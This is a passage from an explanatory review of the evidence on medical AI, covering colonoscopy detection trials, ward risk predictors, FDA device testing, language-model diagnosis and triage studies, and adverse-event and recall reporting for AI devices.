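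This is an excellent result for accuracy, but most adenomas never become cancer, and the large or abnormal-looking ones are the most likely to. The software raised the share of patients found to have advanced growths, which include these adenomas and cancers, only from 11.5% to 12.7%, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy*. So of every 100 patients, eight more learn that they have an adenoma, but only about one more is found to have an advanced growth. The others may be told to come back sooner for another colonoscopy, which costs money, takes up appointments and carries a small risk of injury.

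The benefit also shrinks when the doctors are already good. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a Taiwanese trial with 1,356 participants at hospitals with high detection rates. Colonoscopy with the software was non-inferior overall to colonoscopy without it. Detection rose significantly only in one exploratory subgroup, where the gain came from tiny adenomas and led to more frequent follow-up examinations. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a trial with experienced doctors at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. They found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with the software and 37.7% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

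Experts disagree about whether to recommend routine use of AI in colonoscopy. Supporters argue that removing adenomas prevents cancer, so a method that halves the number missed should prevent some cancers too. Critics respond that nobody has measured this, and that finding many more tiny adenomas could use up colonoscopies that other patients need. Pooled analyses of trials conflict. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 trials and found that two products may improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook. Another analysis of 48 trials, cited in the *Bridging the Precancerous Gap* review, found no significant gain in detecting these lesions or advanced adenomas for any product. The review adds that current guidance recommends neither for nor against routine use,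 because the evidence on important outcomes is so uncertain. That seems right for now, even without considering whether doctors lose skill as they come to rely on the software.

### Can a risk predictor prevent deaths?

Hospitals can measure a risk predictor's effect on deaths much sooner than a screening programme can, because patients on a ward deteriorate over hours or days. A few trials have measured this, with mixed results.

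The most favourable headline result is for CONCERN, an early-warning system that analyses how nurses keep records. Nurses check on a patient more often, and write more notes, when something worries them, sometimes before the vital signs change. The model turns this pattern into a green, yellow or red icon that the whole care team can see. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals to show the icon or not, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). At any given moment, patients in units with the icon had a 36% lower risk of dying (hazard ratio 0.644, 95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in units with the icon and 0.95% in units without it, or one death fewer per 250 patients.

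These figures count a death only if the patient had not already developed sepsis or made an unplanned move to intensive care, because the analysis stopped at each patient's first bad event. It counted 446 deaths. Another 3,921 patients had sepsis or an intensive care transfer first, and if one in ten of them later died, the analysis left out nearly 400 deaths. Including them could favour either group, since the icon group had fewer sepsis cases but more transfers. The icon group also had fewer intensive care units, 9 of 37 compared with 12 of 37 in the other group, and patients in intensive care are more likely to die. The hazard ratio adjusts for this difference, but the raw rates and the figure of one in 250 do not.

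Rossetti and colleagues also published a correction in 2026. They had first reported that hospital stays were 11.2% shorter with CONCERN. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the corrected ratio as 0.96, or about 4% shorter. CONCERN may well save lives, but the size of the effect will remain unclear until someone repeats the trial and counts every death.

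A second positive trial used electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Software used each patient's ECG to estimate their risk of death and warned the doctor if the risk was high. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that among 15,965 individually randomised patients, 3.6% of those in the warning group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others. The reduction occurred mainly in patients the software had classed as high-risk (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90), as one would expect if the warnings were responsible. This is probably the cleanest evidence so far that a risk predictor can prevent deaths, because death from any cause was the trial's primary outcome.

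A similar tool in another trial led to more diagnoses but not to fewer deaths. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested software that detects a weakly pumping heart. Doctors who had the AI's result newly diagnosed the condition in about 1.5% of patients, compared with 1.1% for doctors who did not, a statistically significant difference. Both groups ordered echocardiograms, the ultrasound scans that can confirm the condition, at similar rates (17.1% of patients with the AI and 17.3% without), so the software may have helped doctors choose whom to scan. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly (4.3% and 4.5%), but a month is probably too short for treatment to have a visible effect on survival.

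Yin and colleagues pooled the randomised trials of predictive alerts outside intensive care and found no clear effect on deaths. The odds ratio was 1.22, with a 95% credible interval from 0.61 to 2.31, so the alerts could do anything from cutting the odds of death by 39% to more than doubling them. They left out the CONCERN trial because it mixed ordinary wards with intensive care. They rate their confidence in the estimate as very low, partly because of hospital conditions. In one trial, staff preferred to put the patients who seemed sickest in beds where the AI display was on, which undid some of the randomisation.

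Studies without randomisation report larger benefits, and their designs can explain at least some of the difference. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) reports that a deterioration model at one American academic hospital was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of emergency team calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests. Staff decide when to make the calls and transfers. Gallo and colleagues count a transfer to intensive care as a failure, while Rossetti and colleagues interpret the 25% rise in transfers in their study as a sign of timely rescue. Because both readings are plausible, transfers are a poor surrogate for health.

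In a Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, cardiac arrests were about half as common among patients whose doctors responded to an alert within 24 hours as among those whose doctors did not. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone could respond, would be counted in the second group, which would make responding look protective even if it had no effect. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a better test, a multicentre trial in which hospitals start using a cardiac arrest predictor at randomly assigned times.

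### Three devices out of 1,357

The tools in these trials are exceptions. Only 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices had a registered prospective trial. Of those 34, three had a trial that measured patient outcomes, and 12 had posted results. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) produced these figures for *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* by collecting trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries and searching the medical literature for each product by name.

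Most of the 34 trials were about accuracy. Twenty-eight had a surrogate as their main outcome, 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer, and companies sponsored 32. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

These counts are probably too low. The summary that the FDA publishes when it clears a device can't list a trial that starts later, and the researchers did not systematically look for unregistered studies. They also didn't compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, so the gap may reflect device regulation in general. And a trial with deaths as the outcome would make no sense for software that only measures an organ on a scan. But correcting the undercount is unlikely to change the overall finding much. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* used a different method to examine the FDA's documents for 691 AI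 devices and found six that reported a randomised trial.

Some surrogate measures are tied closely enough to patient outcomes to justify using a tool without an outcome trial. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a Taiwanese trial with 43,234 patients in which an ECG alert for heart attacks cut the median time from arrival to reopening the blocked artery from 96 to 82 minutes. Cardiologists have good reason to think that faster treatment saves heart muscle, so few would insist on a further trial to measure deaths. There is no comparable reason to think that finding an extra tiny adenoma helps patients.

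Abulibdeh and colleagues blame the shortage of trials on incentives. Investors reward a young company for FDA clearance, insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not it improves health, and the maker may replace the tested version before a long trial ends. A company that pays for an outcome trial also risks a negative result, which its competitors avoid by not running trials.

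## How well do language models diagnose, alone and in human hands?

The tools in the trials above each do one job, such as marking a mammogram or scoring a patient's risk. A language model answers whatever question it gets, so its accuracy depends on who describes the illness, how completely, and what that person does with the answer. Researchers have tested language models in four settings: alone on written cases, with doctors working on written cases, with clinicians treating real patients, and with members of the public. The models appear to perform best alone on written cases and worst with members of the public.

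### Written cases

Language models now get near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), so the exams can hardly show which model is better. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) describes a harder test, a peer-reviewed study in which Microsoft's system MAI-DxO diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than generalist physicians and chose medical tests with a lower estimated cost.

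A correct diagnosis can still come with a harmful plan. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured this in *First, do NOHARM*, using a benchmark built from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Three physicians rated each plausible action in a case, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, by how much it would help or harm the patient. The team then asked for a plan from 20 language models and from four clinical AI tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the plan could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have carried that risk in 37% of cases. The four clinical tools made the fewest severe errors.

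### Doctors with a model on the same cases

Wu and colleagues also gave these cases to 101 American generalist physicians. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources only, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any tool they liked, including AI. The physicians scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone.

Physicians who used GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case. The transcripts contain many good suggestions that the physicians left out of their plans. The physicians also had good ideas that the model had missed. The team calculated that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model.

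Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The automatic grader often counted an action as omitted if a plan implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might do without writing them down. The instructions asked both physicians and models for comprehensive plans, but a doctor needs many minutes to write a long answer that a model can produce in seconds.

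### Clinical officers in Kenya

Two large studies with real patients come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year under supervision. Penda's software, AI Consult, checks an officer's notes in the background each time they finish a section of the patient's record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell if it has advice the officer may open, or a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on. Both studies used GPT-4o.

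*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (one fewer for every 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the authors work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

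In a later trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged case by case. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

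These raw rates slightly favour working without AI, but the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the group without AI, while another contributed 90 and 585. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely and that the trial can't distinguish a small one from none. Hospital admission and death would be more convincing outcomes, but only 31 patients had either, and a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in them.

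The notes did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate more often in the AI group (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). But officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for officers without it, so there is no sign that it helped them find more cases. AI Consult reads notes and prompts officers to improve them, so it may improve the notes more than the care. Still, a clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

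Many officers did not act on good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' decision justified in only 284 cases.

### Google's AMIE in Boston

AMIE, a research system from Google, questions patients directly instead of checking a clinician's notes. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, listed possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for the doctor. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

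Ninety-eight of the patients went on to see the doctor. The final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of these cases, among its first three in 75%, and among its first seven in 90%. The researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's record eight weeks later, and in 52 cases no test had confirmed it. The doctors also received AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced their diagnoses and so accounted for some of the agreement. Reviewers who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its lists of diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

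A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. With only 100 chats, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%. The supervisors flagged one hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) and clarified medical points in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. In the hallucination, AMIE placed a patient's past operation in the future. Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) reports that one clinician feared that seeing lymphoma on the list had made a patient anxious.

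The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care. It also excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or did not speak English as their primary language. Patients had to use a computer rather than a phone.

### The public at home

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Qazinform's *Before asking AI about your symptoms, read this guide* cites a King's College London survey in which 15% of UK adults had used AI for health advice instead of contacting a health service.

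In a randomised study, Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 members of the public to assess medical scenarios, either with the help of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ or, in the control group, with their usual sources of information. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The participants were not ill themselves, and people with real symptoms might describe them better or worse than people working from a script.

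The chatbots' answers were not always safe even without this loss. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that Draelos and colleagues put 222 patient questions to Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B and found 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the model.

### Does a health chatbot miss half of all emergencies?

Triage is deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and under-triage is advising less urgent care than the patient needs. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. A month later, Ramaswamy and colleagues published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether the symptoms were played down. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. *CARE-Bench* notes that ChatGPT Health also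 recommended too much care for 65% of the cases that patients could have managed at home.

The first figure is much less reliable than it sounds. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that it rests on four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64 versions of these cases, and 28 of those were about asthma. The original test also required the chatbot to pick one of four letters and did not allow it to ask questions.

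Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of each case to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They changed the wording and the form of the answer but kept the medical facts the same. These are the results for the four emergencies:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with exam-style instructions | Letter, with explanation | 17% |
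| Original, without those instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 21% |

All the under-triaged free-text answers were classed as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". Many told the patient to get care that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. Whether this advice is a mistake depends partly on what the patient says next, and the test did not allow a reply. A physician who checked a sample of the answers also disagreed with the original label for asthma, and thought same-day care was appropriate.

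So the test does not show that chatbots miss half of all emergencies, but it doesn't show that they are safe either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and a conditional plan is safe only if the patient can carry it out. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), playing down the symptoms, as real patients often do, greatly increased the odds of less urgent advice in the original study (odds ratio 11.7). This comparison depends less on which cases count as emergencies. In the follow-up, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of each of two cases, one of asthma and one of ketoacidosis. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 and 9 versions, respectively, and its advice varied most when the message played the symptoms down.

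### Why people get less from a model than it scores alone

A written test case gives the model the relevant facts in medical order, but someone at home has to work out which facts matter and may leave out the one that would change the answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the preformulation gap. The test's author has already turned a vague worry into a clear medical problem, so the score does not measure whether the model could have done it. Doctors do much of this work by asking questions. AMIE's designers had it do the same, and had it summarise its understanding for the patient to correct before offering any diagnosis.

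A model's answer can also be hard to use. *CARE-Bench* describes a reply to a dizzy user that contained relevant medical information but left the one thing to do next until the end. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models often named the right condition during the conversation, but participants did not include it in their final decision.

Finally, people may understand good advice but not follow it. The physicians using GPT-5.4 and the clinical officers using GPT-4o both did this, despite having medical training that users at home usually lack. Some of them may have had good reasons, since a clinician, unlike the model, sees the patient.

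Losses at each step multiply. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it has all the facts, users supply enough of them in 60% of chats, and users keep the right answer in 60% of the chats where the model gives it. Users would then end up with the right answer in 34% of cases (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6). A perfect model would raise this only to 36%. The two 60% figures are invented, but they show why a more accurate model might change little.

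### How the errors differ from an image reader's

An AI image reader looks for a fixed set of findings, so a hospital can compare its output with later diagnoses and count the misses. A language model's omissions are harder to spot because a doctor can check every sentence of an otherwise excellent answer and find nothing wrong. More than 80% of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' benchmark were omissions, such as leaving out a test that the patient needed. In *IatroBench* (2026), six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, all scored worse for harm from omissions than for harm from bad advice.

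Invented findings also need a different kind of check from misread images. A radiologist can look at a harmless spot that an image-reading system has marked as a tumour, but a clinician has to search the record or ask the patient to discover that a language model has invented a detail of the patient's history. Wu and colleagues cite research in which models confidently described medical images that nobody had given them.

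Language models are also sensitive to wording. Every model that Wu and colleagues tested did worse when they changed case details that should not have affected the advice, for example by adding an unrelated illness to the patient's history. Image-reading AI has similar weaknesses, such as sensitivity to the make of scanner, but a hospital knows which scanners it owns, whereas it can't list every way patients describe chest pain.

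### Testing a health chatbot before release

Developers can test a health chatbot before release in three main ways: by giving it questions with fixed answers, having another language model grade its free-text answers, or asking clinicians to review those answers. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) recommends using all three to judge accuracy, safety and usefulness, first on the underlying model and then on each product built with it. Nearly all the authors work for Google, which makes such products.

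Each method has a known weakness. Test questions can leak into a model's training data, which raises its score without making it better at medicine. Clinicians are too slow to review more than a small share of answers. Automatic graders are fast, and the one that Wu and colleagues used agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. That grader used a detailed list of good and bad actions, written for each case and rated by specialists. A grader without such a list may do worse. A grader may also favour answers like its own. In *IatroBench*, Claude Opus did the main grading and received the lowest omission score of the six models.

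Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want developers and clinicians to set a pass mark for each product according to its risks. This makes sense, because a tool that summarises notes needs different standards from one that advises on chest pain. But a developer that helps to set its own pass mark has a reason to set it low, and buyers can't easily compare products that passed different tests.

None of the three methods tests the chatbot with ordinary users. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues leave that to usability tests and pilots shortly before release. Bean and colleagues found that a model with almost perfect answers gave its users no measurable advantage, which suggests that these late tests should count most for a product aimed at the public. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a cheaper intermediate step, in which researchers script the patient's replies to the model's questions in advance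 and score its advice after the exchange.

### Which findings will newer models overturn?

All the models in these studies now have stronger successors, so the error rates of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are poor estimates of those a patient would face today. The 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts in Kenya and the 5% to 13% rate of unsafe answers to patients' questions are probably poor estimates too. AMIE's accuracy with Gemini 2.5 is more of a lower bound than a current figure.

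The evidence that people leave good advice unused will probably stay relevant for longer. Clinicians did so with GPT-4o in Nairobi and again with the much newer GPT-5.4 in the US, although the two groups had different training and were doing different tasks. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models were right 94.9% of the time on their own, so better medical knowledge could not have closed most of the gap between the models alone and people using them.

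Newer models could still narrow the gap, for example by asking for the missing fact or putting the most urgent step first. The six models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested did these things only some of the time. When the models could answer freely, 37% of their replies asked the patient a direct question, ranging from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash.

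## What harms have been reported, and what do the reports miss?

Outside clinical trials, where researchers follow every patient and count what goes wrong, a harm enters the public record only if someone notices it and writes it down. For medical devices in the US, most of that record is in MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a database in which the FDA publishes reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions that may involve a device. The agency receives more than two million such reports a year, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. Very few are about AI, and they don't reliably show how often AI harms patients.

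### How a problem reaches the FDA, or doesn't

Suppose software for detecting strokes on brain scans misses one. The radiologist misses it too, and the patient goes home and has a second, disabling stroke a week later. Several things have to happen before this case appears in MAUDE.

Someone has to discover that the first stroke was visible on the scan and connect the miss with the software. A doctor who compares the scans may call it the radiologist's error, since the radiologist made the decision. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* gives three reasons why hospitals underreport device problems of all kinds: a device's part in an injury goes unrecognised, staff don't know how to report, and not reporting is normal.

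The person who makes the connection then has to tell the maker or the FDA. Whether anyone is obliged to do so depends on who they are and how badly the patient was hurt. These are the main duties in FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*:

| Who knows of the problem | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Tell the FDA within 30 days | Tell the FDA within 30 days | Tell the FDA within 30 days, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
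| Hospital | Tell the FDA and the maker within 10 working days | Tell the maker within 10 working days | No duty |
| Doctor's office, individual clinician or patient | No duty | No duty | No duty |

The manufacturer's reporting deadline drops to five working days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. But a hospital that notices its software missing obvious strokes does not have to tell anyone if no one has been harmed yet. It also has little to gain from a voluntary report, which takes staff time and mostly benefits other hospitals.

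Next, the maker must record the complaint and evaluate whether it qualifies, but many wrong outputs don't fit the legal idea of a malfunction. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the example of a tool that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out not to have it, that doesn't show the tool malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be free of the disease. If the tool gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, but each report describes only one case, and no single case can prove the miscalibration.

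Even a report that gets through all these steps may contain too little information to be useful. Babic and colleagues analysed 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not state whether the person reporting was a health professional. The missing locations are a particular problem for AI because its accuracy can vary between hospitals. The two reports filed as deaths both concerned users of a home blood glucose monitor, and the relative who called the company did not link the death to the device in either case.

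In March 2026, the FDA announced that a new system, AEMS, would replace MAUDE by the end of May and publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. Faster publication helps people who read the reports, but it doesn't address unreported problems.

### What Reuters found

In a February 2026 investigation, which appears in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), Reuters searched for reports about the 1,357 products then on the FDA's list of AI devices. It found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025, or roughly one in 7,000 of all device reports, at two million a year. At least 115 of the 1,401 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

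The other reports may have nothing to do with AI. Many products on the list are machines with an AI component, and a report of a broken scanner part counts the same as a report of a missed tumour. But 115 could be too low, because a clinician who sees a wrong result often can't tell whether the software caused it.

Some of the reports describe possible diagnostic failures. One report described an allegation that Sonio Detect, which helps analyse ultrasound scans during pregnancy, was mislabelling parts of the fetus. It included no mention of harm to a patient, and the product's owner, Samsung Medison, said that it did not indicate a safety issue. At least 16 reports contained claims that implanted heart monitors made by Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the monitors had missed only one event. It attributed some of the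 other reports to data display problems or user confusion, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. The number of missed events therefore remains uncertain, and Medtronic has most of the evidence needed to establish it.

The reports are also unevenly spread. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports, about only 36 of the 691 devices it examined. In the sample Babic and colleagues used, two products accounted for 594 of the 943 reports: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and the home glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are unusually bad, because their makers may just be unusually conscientious about reporting. Some of the glucose monitor reports resulted from user error, such as using an expired test strip. A system for monitoring patients remotely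 had only two reports, but in both, an emergency alert had failed to reach the staff who needed it.

These totals differ partly because MAUDE doesn't mark which devices use AI, so each team has to match reports to its own list of products. Each team also chooses which years to cover.

The FDA also has fewer specialists to investigate than before. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's main unit for testing such devices left in early 2025, some through layoffs. A government spokesman replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product and is still recruiting.

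### The TruDi case

The most serious injuries in the Reuters investigation involve TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head during sinus surgery. TruDi is a good example of what incident reports can and can't establish, but it offers no evidence about how often diagnostic tools fail because it is not diagnostic AI.

In 2021, about three years after TruDi went on sale, Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system would use machine learning. Until then, the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. By November 2025, the agency had received reports of at least 100 more malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least 10 people were hurt. Most of the injuries allegedly occurred after the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal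 fluid leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit claims Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not check this because a court order protects the supporting documents. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says no credible evidence connects TruDi or its AI with any of the injuries, and that the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong.

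Integra is right about what a report can prove. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but MAUDE has no data on how often surgeons use a device. If they used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, reports would have risen about as much even if the risk per operation had not changed. One incident can also lead to several reports. The same surgeon carried out both operations that ended in strokes, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the device.

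It is also unclear which part of TruDi would be at fault. According to Acclarent, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest safe path between two points. Most of the injury reports concern the position of the instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI.

None of this shows that the AI is harmless. Nobody has published a comparison that could settle whether it caused harm. That would require the number of operations before and after the change, and the system's records from the operations that went wrong. The ninefold rise in reports is a good reason to demand this data, but reports alone can't establish much more than the need for it.

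### Why misuse harms patients more often than faults do

Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia read 266 MAUDE reports, filed between 2015 and October 2021, about 25 devices that use machine learning. In 248 cases the device had a problem, and 33 of these (13%) harmed a patient. In the other 18, the problem was how someone had used the device, and 10 of these (56%) harmed a patient, about four times the rate for device problems.

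The most likely explanation is that many faults are obvious. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports, and most of its problems were mechanical, such as a scan that stopped halfway. Staff can see this and repeat the scan, which usually exposes the patient to some extra X-rays. Someone who misuses a device that is working normally may have nothing to alert them. Five people who were having heart attacks took a reading with a home ECG device, which showed a normal heart rhythm. The device can detect certain irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, as its label states. One of the five put off going to hospital because of the result.

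The manufacturer classed these cases as user error. That is correct according to the instructions, but a frightened person with chest pain is quite likely to take "normal" to mean that nothing is wrong. Better training would not help much, since the users were members of the public, but a warning next to the result might.

The fourfold difference probably exaggerates the danger of misuse. Manufacturers must report a dangerous malfunction even if it hurt nobody, whereas people rarely report harmless misuse. Manufacturers also filed 241 of the 266 reports, and they have a reason to blame the user. Algorithm errors were the main cause in only 25 cases, which could mean that such errors are rare or that people seldom recognise them.

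### What recalls add

A recall is stronger evidence than a report, because it means the maker has decided to correct or withdraw the product. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, counting a recall once for each device it covered. Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

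The 43% is the share of recalls that came early, not a device's chance of an early recall. 96.6% of the devices got through their first year without one. Many were only a few years old when the researchers counted, so any later recalls had not happened yet, which raises the share of early ones. Lee and colleagues call recalls uncommon.

They also found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high for those made by publicly traded companies. They suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products too early. But these companies may also have more customers to find faults and larger departments to deal with them, so their higher odds of recall may partly reflect better detection.

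In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined what predicts a recall. Makers had recalled 43 of 903 devices authorised by August 2024, typically about 15 months after authorisation.

| Type of device | Number recalled |
|---|---|
| With a published clinical performance study | 13 of 505 (2.6%) |
| Without such a study | 17 of 218 (7.8%) |
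| No information about a study | 13 of 180 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 14 of 664 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 29 of 239 (12.1%) |

In the first three rows, the risk of recall is two-thirds lower for devices tested on patients, but most of that difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for the devices' other characteristics. For a typical device with no safety reports, they estimate a 3.7% risk of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not, and the uncertainty around each figure is much larger than the gap. Where information about a study was missing, the hazard ratio was 1.39 (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52). Ren and colleagues count this as a link because their model gives at least an 80% probability that the risk is higher. By the stricter standard used in most medical research, the study does not show that clinical evidence prevents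 recalls.

Hardware was the clearest predictor of recall (hazard ratio 4.45, 1.92 to 10.66). A scanner has motors, cables and a power supply that can fail, so many recalls of AI devices may have nothing to do with AI. The low recall rate for software alone may also miss some problems, because makers can fix software with updates that they don't label recalls, and Lee and colleagues could not count those.

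Devices with reported use problems also had a higher risk of recall (hazard ratio 3.33, 0.97 to 10.71). This fits the Australian finding, though the interval just includes no effect. Manufacturers' safety notices in Europe also predicted American recalls, but a notice may be the European announcement of the same fault. The analysis did not record whether the notice came before the recall.

### Harm that nobody reports

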